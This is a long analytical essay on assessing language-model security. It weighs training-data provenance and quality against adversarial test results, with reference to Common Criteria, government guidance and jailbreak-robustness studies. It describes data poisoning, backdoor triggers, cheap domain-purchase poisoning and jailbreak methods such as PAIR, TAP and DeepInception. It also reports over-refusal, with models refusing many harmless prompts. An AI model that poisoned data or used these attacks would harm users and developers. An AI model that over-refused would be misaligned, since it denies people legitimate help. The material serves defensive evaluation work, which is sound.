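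The institutes also don't always test the system that an attacker would encounter. UK AISI runs some tests with safety filters turned off to learn what a model is capable of, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute also studies training data. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, and in October 2026 it reported that filtering the pre-training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

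## The middle view, and what standards and laws require

A third position is that the assessor should check where the policy data came from and whether anyone tampered with them, and lower the security rating if either check fails. The assessor would not rate the quality of the data, such as how accurate the labels are or how much of the policy the data cover, because behavioural tests should reveal the effects of poor quality.

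The argument for this split is that tests find accidental flaws more easily than sabotage. Labellers who overlook the login rule may teach the model to reveal account details to anyone who claims to be support staff, but posing as staff is one of the first things a tester would try. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to use. Tests are therefore a better substitute for a quality review than for a record of who handled the data.

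Integrity checks are also faster and leave less room for dispute. A computer can compare the fingerprint of Chen and colleagues' tag-and-case pairs with a stored one in seconds, and any two auditors will get the same answer. Reading the pairs would take weeks, and two readers could still disagree about whether the examples cover enough kinds of conflict.

In practice the split is less clear. When the same annotators label both the training data and the test, as in the medical example, the test will miss their mistakes. An integrity check will miss them too, because the file is exactly what the annotators delivered. It will also miss poison that was in a supplier's file before anyone first fingerprinted it. To catch that poison, someone has to examine the examples themselves, which is much of the work of a quality review.

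### Confidence as a separate result

In a variant of this view, evidence about the data affects only the assessor's confidence in the test result, and the assessor reports the result and the confidence separately. Model C, with excellent records and a 30% attack success rate, would get a poor result with high confidence, while Model D, with poor records and a 5% rate, would get a good result with low confidence.

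A buyer can then set a minimum for each. If A is the attack success rate and L the assurance level, the buyer accepts a model only when

A ≤ a and L ≥ ℓ

where a is the highest success rate the buyer will tolerate and ℓ the lowest assurance level. A hospital might set a at 10% and ℓ at level 3 and reject both models. A company that wants a chatbot for its lunch menu might also set a at 10% but accept level 1, and buy Model D. Nobody has to decide how many points of attack success good records are worth, which was the difficulty with a single weighted score. The buyer still has to choose two thresholds, but can base them on what a failure would cost.

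A short calculation shows how records can matter when the test result stays the same. Let p be the chance, before testing, that someone planted a backdoor, and d the chance that the tests would expose it. If the tests find nothing, and a clean model never triggers a false alarm, the remaining chance of a backdoor is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 1% and d at 20%, a clean test lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.8%. If strict control over the data had cut p to 0.1%, the chance after the same clean test would be about 0.08%. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is about ten times smaller in the second.

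By the same formula, the records matter less when the tests are strong. If the tests could expose 95% of backdoors, a clean result would leave a risk of about 0.05% even with no control over the data, which is lower than the risk with strict control and weak tests. These numbers are invented, and an assessor would have to estimate both p and d. Researchers can estimate d by planting backdoors and counting how many the tests find. Estimating p is much harder, because successful tampering may never be discovered.

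### The precedent of Common Criteria

Evaluators of ordinary IT products have long combined the two kinds of evidence in this way. Agencies from twelve countries contributed to Common Criteria (2022), a framework for judging the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The framework defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each is a fixed package of requirements from several classes, two of which correspond closely to the two sides of this dispute.

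The life-cycle support class covers how the developer tracks versions of the product, controls who may change them, protects the development environment and delivers the result. The vulnerability assessment class covers the evaluator's search for weaknesses. Requirements in each class have numbered grades, and higher grades are stricter. The table shows one requirement from each class.

| Level | Security of the development environment | Vulnerability assessment | Attacker the product must resist |
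|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | none | grade 1 | none specified; the evaluator searches public sources and runs tests |
| EAL2 | none | grade 2 | basic |
| EAL3 | grade 1 | grade 2 | basic |
| EAL4 | grade 1 | grade 3 | enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | grade 1 | grade 4 | moderate |
| EAL6 | grade 2 | grade 5 | high |
| EAL7 | grade 2 | grade 5 | high |

The step from EAL2 to EAL3 is the closest match to the variant. The product faces the same strength of attacker at both levels, but at EAL3 the developer must also show that it controls who can change the product and protects it from tampering during development. The evaluator also sees more of the design and more complete tests. These additions give the evaluator more reason to trust the outcome.

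A developer cannot substitute one kind of evidence for the other, as a weighted average would allow. Common Criteria does not recognise a claim to a level if any of that level's requirements is missing, so a product that withstands expert attackers still cannot reach EAL3 if its developer has no tamper controls. The developer may claim EAL2 with a stronger vulnerability analysis added, if it justifies the addition. Perfect records do not make up for a failed vulnerability analysis either.

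The lowest levels also offer a way to treat a developer that shares little. An evaluator can complete EAL1 without the developer's help, much as CAISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 by downloading it. EAL2 requires some design information and test results, and suits cases where access to the developer is limited. Under a similar scheme for language models, a company that withheld its policy data would get a low level of assurance, however well its model performed under attack, but it would not fail.

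EAL4 is the highest level that a developer is likely to be able to add to an existing product line at a reasonable cost, but missing records about policy data may be impossible to add later. If nobody recorded who produced a contractor's preference labels, and the contractor has since closed, the developer must either discard the labels and retrain the model or accept a lower assurance level.

In April 2026, ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that publish the same framework, issued a second edition of the part that defines these levels (ISO/IEC, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2026).

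### Where the comparison with trained models fails

Evidence about how a developer built a product is more informative for ordinary software than for a trained model. At EAL4 and above, evaluators see some or all of the source code for the product's security functions, and can often work out from it how the product will handle an untested input. Policy data are the closest thing a language model has to source code for its rules, but they are a much poorer guide to its behaviour, as Anthropic's inconclusive search of its own training data showed. A full set of records should therefore add less confidence in a language model than in a firewall.

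Software evaluators can also concentrate on the parts of a product that enforce security. They must do so at EAL7, the strictest level, because the formal analysis it requires is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. A language model has no separate part that enforces security, since the parameters it uses to write a poem also determine whether it reveals a PIN. The comparison with software works better for filters, which have one narrow task.

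Tamper controls are designed for products whose developer decides who can contribute to them. Developers often lack that control over policy data, because product logs may become training data. A customer who adds examples through those logs doesn't violate any access rule, so restricting access to the development environment doesn't stop them.

Developers may also retrain an LLM on new feedback many times after an assessment. Common Criteria treats maintaining a product's assurance during use as separate from establishing it in an evaluation. In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a specification for systems that change after assessment, under which organisations keep collecting evidence of compliance instead of relying on a single audit. For policy data, that would mean checking each new batch of labels when it arrives and repeating the attacks after each round of training.

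### What the official texts ask for

Several governments and standards bodies have written guidance on data for AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK to advise organisations that use AI systems. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's guidance on secure software to companies that develop AI models. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard. The EU's AI Act is law, and Davenport (2025) sets out its main requirements for data in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Davenport leads one of the groups writing the technical standards that support the Act.

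| Text | Does it cover policy data? | Integrity or quality? | Does the result count towards a security verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes, by name | Both, with more detail on integrity | No verdict; a failed database check should stop training |
| Booth and colleagues | Yes, by name | Integrity, and quality where it affects security | No verdict; developers may attest to what they did |
| ETSI | Yes, by name | Both | No rating; conformance requires both data checks and security tests |
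| AI Act, Article 10 (Davenport) | Yes, in high-risk systems | Quality | No; it is a legal duty in its own right |

Of these texts, ETSI's standard comes closest to the middle view, because a developer must meet its requirements on both data and testing. None of the texts combines data evidence and attack results into a score, and none has assurance levels like those of Common Criteria.

### Signatures, certificates and the life cycle

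NSA and its partners ask developers to digitally sign the datasets they use for fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which together make up most policy data. After the original version is signed, anyone who changes the dataset should sign the change. The agencies also recommend a provenance database that users can add to but not edit, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run begins, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

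A table in the guidance lists the data-security work for each of six life-cycle stages, from planning to operation. When developers collect data, they should check its integrity and authenticity and control access to it. When they build the model, they should protect the data from tampering and ensure its quality. At the "Verify & Validate" stage, the table lists both data-integrity checks and adversarial testing. The agencies therefore treat both as part of checking a model before release, but they do not explain what to conclude if the data fails the integrity checks and the model still passes adversarial testing.

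They also want developers to repeat this stage whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and to protect the feedback as carefully as the original training data. This partly addresses the problem of customers whose conversations become training examples. A signature can show which conversations entered the dataset and that no one edited them afterwards, but not whether a customer was honest.

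The agencies advise buyers of outside data or models to consider requiring a formal certificate in which the supplier attests that its systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data can sign truthfully. The certificate would be stronger if it also described how the supplier looked for such data. The agencies do say that suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, such as test results.

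The guidance gives the example of some large image datasets that are lists of web addresses, with the images themselves stored on other people's sites. When a site's domain registration expires, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the images. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset. If the person who compiled the list stored a fingerprint of each image, anyone who downloads the images later can detect the swap. But pages that a program collects from the open web have no approved original to compare them with.

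Policy data usually come from narrower sources, which makes fingerprints more useful. A contractor can fingerprint its preference labels before sending them, and the developer can confirm that the labels didn't change in transit.

The agencies separate integrity from quality less sharply than the middle view does. The definition of data integrity they cite covers both unexpected changes to the data and how far the data can be trusted, given their history and their conformance with the organisation's rules. A preference label that contradicts the policy could fail that definition even if nobody had changed it since it was made. The guidance also recommends regular audits for data that would make a system systematically inaccurate, and training and evaluation sets that do not overlap, so an assessor who followed all of it would be doing most of a quality review.

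### Checks without a pass mark

Booth and colleagues refer throughout to "aligning" data as well as training and fine-tuning data, so policy data are plainly within their scope. They give high priority to protecting these data from unauthorised changes and to analysing them before use for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity (too little variety) and tampering. Bias and homogeneity are matters of quality, but they are included because the stated aim is to keep out data likely to harm the model's cybersecurity, whatever the cause. This is close to the argument that a labelling error can be a security weakness even if nobody introduced it deliberately.

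The guidance is less strict about provenance. Tracking it has medium priority, and developers who don't know where data came from should record the gap. This is realistic, since much open data is incompletely documented and a rule against all data of unknown origin would stop a good deal of legitimate work. But a developer could follow the guidance while training on preference labels from unknown people. An assessor would learn that the gap exists, but the guidance would not help them decide how much it matters.

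Booth and colleagues list testing as a separate practice in their guidance, also with high priority. They say developers should test every model for vulnerabilities and test it again when they retrain it or add new sources of data. They suggest that developers consider storing the training and aligning data securely, because reviewing it after a test finds a problem can help identify some root causes. The data are used here to diagnose the problem and do not affect the verdict on the model's security.

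Booth and colleagues stress that their guidance is a starting point and not a checklist, and that organisations should choose among the practices according to risk and cost. A company can therefore say that it follows the guidance without having done any particular check. A buyer who wants more can write the checks into a contract. The guidance provides for an agreement that specifies who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to it. Those attestations could serve as evidence in an assessment, although the guidance doesn't require this use.

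It also links many of its recommendations to the 2023 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. The 2025 edition has an entry on data and model poisoning that covers both pre-training and fine-tuning data. The list describes risks and defences but does not provide a way to rate a model.

None of this guidance specifies how much analysis is enough. NSA and its partners admit that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of the training sets of large general-purpose models, and they call the filtering a best-effort task. This is a serious problem if the result is to count towards a verdict. One developer could run a simple search for duplicates, another could spend a month looking for poisoned data, and both could report that they searched and found none. A rating that treated the two reports as equal would reward the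 less thorough search.

### What a European standard makes compulsory

ETSI's standard requires developers to check and sanitise the data they can access, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. The standard defines sanitisation as removing errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, so the requirement covers both quality and integrity. Developers must also keep an audit trail for their datasets.

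The requirements for documenting sources vary more. For training data from public sources, developers shall document where the data came from, how they obtained them and how the model uses them. ETSI's reason is that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and the developer will then need to know whether it used them. For fine-tuning data and human feedback, the standard only recommends that developers name the sources in their documentation, such as the contractor who ranked the model's answers, although those rankings may influence what the model refuses far more than a public web page does. The audit trail may fill this gap, depending on how much detail a developer puts in it.

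Security testing falls under a separate principle. Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and should use independent testers. Someone who adopts a released model shall run its evaluations again. A developer therefore does not conform to the standard if it keeps no audit trail, even if its model withstands every attack, or if it releases an untested model, even if its records are perfect. A developer without an audit trail has not met the baseline, but the standard does not classify its model as less secure. An assessor can therefore treat the missing audit trail as a compliance failure, a reason for lower confidence, or both.

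ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025. The national standards bodies of ETSI's members had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard refers to a companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformance.

### Risks that existing controls cover, and risks they miss

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief from the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) argues that much of the problem of securing AI data is familiar, though policymakers often treat it as wholly new. He divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components, including training data, testing data and model weights, and compares the risks to each with existing security standards. For theft, leaks and unauthorised access, he finds that established controls such as encryption, access limits and continuous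 monitoring can provide much of the protection needed. A company that already protects its payroll records properly knows most of what it needs to stop a stranger from copying or editing its preference data.

He names two risks that those controls do not adequately cover. One is poisoned training data, which calls for ways to filter the data. The other is backdoors planted through tampered data or changes to the model's architecture, which call for tests of the model itself. Encryption would not stop a contractor with authorized access from delivering poisoned labels, because it protects bad labels and good ones alike.

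This is a problem for the simplest form of the middle view. Established controls handle the parts of data integrity that are easy to check, such as whether a file changed after delivery. They are weakest when a trusted source supplies bad examples, which is the attack that makes data integrity important for the model's behaviour. An assessor who checks only signatures and access logs would give a developer credit for solving the easier problem. To address the harder one, the assessor also needs to examine the examples for security risks, test thoroughly for planted behaviour, or both.

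Sherman recommends a practice he calls "Know Your Supplier", in which an organisation checks that its suppliers and partners have suitable protections. This would help with the contractor, since a developer that knows who produced its labels can check those people's work more closely and remove their labels if it later finds a problem. But a supplier with a good reputation may still have dishonest employees.

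### The EU's rules

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some systems for recruitment and credit scoring. As Davenport sets out, when developers train such a system with data, their training, validation and testing datasets must meet quality criteria. They must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Article 10 does not distinguish between stages of training, so on a plain reading it covers the policy data of a language model that forms part of a high-risk system. It does not apply to a general chatbot outside that category.

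This is the reverse of the middle view. Article 10 sets requirements for data quality directly, while attacks are covered in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The measures it calls for, where appropriate, include preventing and detecting attacks on the training data and protecting against hostile inputs. A provider has to meet both articles, so even a model that resists every attack does not excuse an unrepresentative dataset.

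The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Omnibus law on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Companies that supply general-purpose models, including most large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation that covers the type and origin of their training data and how they curated it, and to publish a summary of the content they used. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for the documentation. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A regulator could read the documentation alongside the test results, but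 neither article explains how a gap in one should affect the judgement of the other, even though a thoroughly documented model can still fail testing.

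## Does better policy data make a model more robust?

The standards and laws described above call for developers to check their policy data, on the assumption that good data make a model more secure. Researchers can test this by training a model on each of two versions of a dataset and attacking both models. "Better" data can mean more examples, more accurate labels, more varied attacks, or answers written in a more useful format. Few experiments isolate the effect of one of these by holding the others constant.

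### What an audit found in a widely used dataset

Developers have used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a well-known collection of preference data, to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) is an external audit of it. In about 73% of the dataset's conversations, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the rest, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two, which made the other the preferred answer. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to encourage variety, and some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

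The auditors read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as more harmless. They judged 11.8% acceptable because the model declined for a safety reason or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said it didn't understand. In the remaining 43.7%, the model went along with the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority group, and the crowdworker had preferred that answer only because the other was worse. If the sample is typical, about 18,000 of the preferred answers are harmful and about 5,000 are acceptable.

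Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers only to compare answers, so they did not necessarily make mistakes. These pairs are real cases of the problem in the earlier example, where both answers give away the PIN and the ranking cannot record that both did. In one pair, the user wants to frame someone for a murder, and the auditors call both answers toxic.

In BeaverTails, a later dataset built partly from Anthropic's material, annotators ranked the answers and also judged each one separately against 14 categories of harm. They found 45% of the preferred answers harmful, about the same share as in Anthropic's data. Unlike Anthropic's data, BeaverTails records which answers are harmful, so a developer can leave them out.

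The audit's overall proportions are more reliable than its label on any single conversation. Only one person labelled each conversation, and when the team labelled 400 of them a second time, agreement was moderate (kappa 0.50). But the totals were similar in both passes, with 162 and 170 harmful answers and 184 and 183 unhelpful ones.

### When an apology counts as a refusal

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three models on the dataset: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose old models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to this dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through DPO, the preference training described earlier. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset, another on all of it, and a third on everything except conversations whose prompt contained one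 of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

The team tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 harmful ones. The table shows each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts, then on the harmful ones.

| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
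| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Adding the harmless part of the dataset raised the measured rate of refusals of harmful prompts from almost nothing to between 44% and 63%, but this may overstate how much safer the models became. A program counted the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When the team asked the fully trained Pythia how to terminate a contract, it apologised, said it did not understand and asked the user to rephrase. That reply contains the phrase, so the program could count it as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the fully trained GPT-2 and in 0.1% of those from the version trained only on helpful conversations.

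The audit suggests an explanation. Nearly half of the preferred answers in the harmless part failed to do what was asked, and the models had learned to imitate them. An unknown share of the "refusals" in the table may therefore be confused replies. This matters for security because someone who gets a confused reply can ask again in simpler words, while a model that has learned to recognise harmful requests might refuse the second version too.

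Looking at the data helped here because it changed how an assessor should read a score. A more careful behavioural test would also have revealed the problem, since anyone who read a few dozen answers would have noticed the apologies. The data added a likely cause and a way to fix the problem.

The team used the filtered version to test whether the models associated certain groups with harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, where people were trying to provoke bad answers, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. In a second test, the team put each of the 50 terms into the same set of prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Counting words before training would have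 roughly predicted this pattern. With the filtered data, refusals of harmless prompts fell for almost every term.

Chehbouni and colleagues stress that they did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset, and the XSTest results show why. Filtering reduced refusals of harmful prompts in all three models. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, a crude measure of how well a model tells them apart, fell from 27.5 to 26.0 points for GPT-2 and from 28.2 to 22.2 for Pythia, but rose from 36.6 to 37.9 for OPT. Removing about 4% of the training examples made the models refuse less overall without making them consistently better at choosing what to refuse.

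None of this measures resistance to attack. The harmful prompts in XSTest are plain requests, not jailbreaks. Models this small and old may also learn differently from current ones. The team did not train a model on corrected labels, either. The audit's proportions suggest that the dataset contains about 5,000 acceptable conversations. Training one model on those and another on 5,000 chosen at random, then attacking both, would isolate the effect of label quality far better than the comparison with no harmless data.

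### Seven hundred examples against forty thousand

Other researchers have asked how many examples a model needs and whether it helps to choose them carefully. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal state whether it was going to refuse:

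refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in the text, the probe learns w and b from examples, and σ is the logistic function. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply just before the answer. These models seemed to detect that the request was harmful but answered it anyway.

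The team used this drop to choose training data. For each example, they subtracted the score at the end of the reasoning from the highest score during it. They started with 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and kept the 700 with the largest drops. They compared this selection with examples picked by a keyword rule or a guard model, and with the full set. The table gives attack success rates for two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

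| Training examples | Direct requests, 8B | Direct requests, 7B | Jailbreaks, 8B | Jailbreaks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 21,000 chosen by keywords | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The models trained on the full set had a lower attack success rate than the 700-example models in all four columns, although Yin and colleagues call their safety comparable. The small set achieved between 76% and 93% of the full set's improvement, and it lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, slightly less. For jailbreaks on the 7B model, the attack success rate was 6% with the small set and 1% with the full set. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at those rates,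 at least one would succeed 46% of the time against the first model and 10% of the time against the second.

The comparison also cannot show that choosing the examples helped, because it does not include 700 examples picked at random, which might have done nearly as well. Comparing the three selected sets with one another cannot show this either, because they differ in size as well as in how the team chose them. The jailbreak test and the training data both come from WildJailbreak, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

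### How many examples, and of what

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, did use random selection. Their dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples in which the model first summarises the answer it would give, then checks the summary against a safety policy, and only then answers or refuses. They reason that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but that the purpose usually becomes clear once someone starts to answer it.

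The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on random subsets of this dataset and found that 500 examples worked about as well as the full set. This is better evidence that a small set can be enough than Yin and colleagues' comparison, because the examples weren't chosen for quality. It also suggests that the size of a safety dataset is a poor measure of its quality.

The model also went through the small sets 15 times, with a smaller batch size, and through the full set twice. Even so, it processed about 7,500 examples when trained on a small set and 161,000 when trained on the full set, so extra training time does not explain why the small set did so well.

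The tests are a more serious limitation. Cao and colleagues tested the models trained on small sets with plain harmful requests and three attacks. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites a request until the target complies, though the PAIR prompts used here had been developed against a different model. PAP relies on personas and role-play, and DeepInception hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. The full dataset contains PAIR and PAP examples, so a random 500 would include about 46 PAIR examples and 55 PAP examples. Only DeepInception was new to the model, and it was easy to resist: ordinary safety training on WildJailbreak already reduced its success rate to 3%. The experiment therefore shows that 500 examples can protect against familiar attacks and one weak unfamiliar one.

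A second experiment used harder attacks and comes closer to separating the effect of format from the effect of variety. It compares Qwen2.5-7B before safety training with three trained versions. The first was trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary answers. The second was trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples with answers in the new format. The third was trained on the full ReSA dataset, which adds about 17,000 examples made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, an attack that generates variations on jailbreaks written by people. The added examples included none made with TAP, which searches through many rewritten versions of a request, or ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it in a new scenario.

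| Training | GPTFuzzer | TAP | ReNeLLM | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 73% | 74% | 29% |
| 262,000 ordinary answers | 1% | 52% | 24% | 3% |
| 63,000 in the new format | 25% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| 80,000 in the new format, with more attack types | 4% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

These are attack success rates according to the HarmBench classifier, one of the team's three automatic judges. Another judge, Llama Guard, had helped select the training examples, so its scores could favour the models trained on them.

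The new format cut TAP's success rate from 52% to 21%, although the dataset was only a quarter of the size. The format may not explain the whole drop, because the team also filtered the examples and used other models to write the new answers. Adding more types of attack cut the rate again, from 21% to 10%. The extra 17,000 examples made the dataset larger as well as more varied, but if 500 examples can do nearly as well as 80,000, size alone probably doesn't explain the second drop. Variety therefore seems to have helped against attacks that the model had not trained on.

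Those attacks may not have been very new to the model. TAP, like PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's responses, so training on PAIR already exposes a model to something similar. An attack that works on a different principle would better test whether the protection carries over.

Against GPTFuzzer, however, the new format did worse, which someone who knew only that it was better on average would not have expected. The model trained on it failed a quarter of the time, while the model trained on ordinary answers almost never failed. Including only 779 GPTFuzzer examples in the training data lowered the failure rate to 4%, so covering this particular attack made a large difference.

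The choice of judge affects the measured attack success rate as much as some of these changes to the data. For an untrained Llama-3.1-8B under PAIR, the rate is 74% when scored by Llama Guard and 42% when scored by the HarmBench classifier. Two datasets can be meaningfully compared only if the same judge scored both models, and even then, differences of a few points may depend on which judge was used.

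Attack success rates also don't reflect some improvements in the data. Cao and colleagues included 524 examples about self-harm in which the right response is supportive, not a plain refusal. Two judging models rated the trained models' answers above a plain refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons. An auditor checking whether the dataset fits the policy should look for such examples, because a model trained without them that simply refused would get the same attack success rate.

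### Misleading words and formatting

A model can learn to refuse for the wrong reason. If the word "exploit" appears in the training data mostly in harmful requests, the model may refuse any request that contains it, even a question from someone defending a network. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a lexical shortcut in *DeShortcut-Align*. They also describe a formatting shortcut, in which refusals depend on the template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

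A model can score well while relying on either shortcut. The team used a form of reinforcement learning to train a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The trained model blocked 99.9% of attacks on average, but it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in three tests of over-refusal. Another version, trained with supervised fine-tuning, blocked 99% of one set of harmful requests with the template and 78% without it. Commercial services normally add the template automatically, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out.

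To find the words that set off refusals, Liu and colleagues hid one word or word fragment of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's refusal:

sensitivity of word i = | average of [ log π(y_t | prompt without word i) − log π(y_t | full prompt) ] |

Here y_t is one token (a word or part of a word) of the refusal, π is the probability that the model gives it, and the average covers every token in the refusal. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.1 with the full prompt. If it falls to −0.9 when "exploit" is hidden and to −0.12 when "the" is hidden, "exploit" scores 0.8 and "the" scores 0.02.

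The team took the highest-scoring words from each harmful request and had a language model write a harmless request that used the same words. They added these requests, with helpful answers, to the training data. They also changed the training method, so that the model practised each answer both with and without access to the template:

loss = L(answer | full prompt) + α · L(answer | prompt with template hidden)

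L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and α sets how much the second part counts. The team tried each change separately on the 7B model, so their results separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

| Supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model | Attack success, template present | Average fall in attacks blocked without the template | Harmless prompts refused |
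|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and loss | 9.8% | 12.8 points | 48.7% |
| New data, ordinary loss | 14.1% | 14.4 points | 28.0% |
| Ordinary data, new loss | 8.9% | 4.8 points | 48.0% |
| New data and new loss | 13.9% | 3.6 points | 33.7% |

Most people would consider the new dataset better because it teaches a finer distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It reduced over-refusal by more than 20 points, but on these tests it also raised the attack success rate from 9.8% to 14.1%, and it did not fix the dependence on the template. A developer may accept that tradeoff, but it shows why people reviewing data quality cannot assume that every improvement in the data also improves security.

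Liu and colleagues also ran the random comparison that Yin and colleagues' table lacks. They built harmless requests around randomly chosen words and kept the ordinary loss. Over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, about two-thirds of the improvement they got by choosing words with the sensitivity score, but attack success rose to 19.8%. Choosing words by score gave better results on both measures. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that curation can matter when the rest of the procedure stays the same, though it comes from a single model.

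The combined method looks better against attacks that search for a weakness. Liu and colleagues tested it against PAIR, TAP and GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to adjust the text of a prompt. The attacks' average success rate was 17.3% against ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3% against the version with both changes. On the earlier set of tests, ordinary fine-tuning did better, with a rate of 9.8% compared with 13.9% for both changes. An assessor who ran only one set of tests could have reached a different conclusion about which model was safer depending on the set they chose. The results for PAIR, TAP and GCG don't separate the effect of the new data from that of the new loss, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

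### The same data with a different training method

The third row of the last table is the best evidence that training method matters independently of data. With the dataset unchanged, the new loss reduced the average fall in blocked attacks from 12.8 points to 4.8. It also reduced the model's failure rate without its template from 22% to 6% on the harmful requests mentioned earlier, whereas changing only the data left that rate at 20%. An auditor who examined only the training data could not have predicted the new loss's effect, because both models were trained on the same dataset.

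Yin and colleagues traced the sudden drop in the refusal score to a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Without any further training, they switched off 3% of the heads, and attack success fell below 10% in models that had been much easier to attack. They do not recommend this as a practical fix, because it can interfere with the model's other abilities. But it shows that a model trained on weak policy data may still be able to recognise harmful requests. If it recognises them but fails to act on that, a few hundred examples may be enough to correct the fault, which might also explain why small datasets did so well in these experiments.

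Cao and colleagues also trained a version of their model with reinforcement learning. It wrote its own summaries and answers, and received a reward when both were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success across the seven attacks and the plain requests fell from 4.5% with fine-tuning to 0.7% with reinforcement learning. Success under TAP fell from 10% to zero, although ReNeLLM still succeeded 3% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the new loss, because the model learned from its own answers and so the training examples changed too. Auditors would also face the same difficulty as with IH-Challenge, since much of the text the model learned from did not exist until training began.

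### What an auditor could measure before training

A quality score should count towards a security rating only if an auditor can calculate it before training and it predicts how well the finished model will resist unfamiliar attacks. An auditor can't calculate two of the measures described here from the dataset alone, because Yin and colleagues' score requires a model's internal state and Liu and colleagues' requires a model's probabilities. Both measure how a particular model responds to an example, so the same dataset could score well for one model and badly for another. A developer can easily calculate both, but an outside auditor would need access to the model.

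Other measures need only the data. An auditor can count examples, but 500 random examples did about as well as 80,000 against the attacks that Cao and colleagues tried. The effect of label accuracy is harder to judge because none of these teams trained the same model on the same prompts, once with correct labels and once with incorrect ones, and then attacked both versions. The Helpful and Harmless audit shows that poor preferred answers are common and can distort a refusal score, but not how much security a developer would gain by correcting them.

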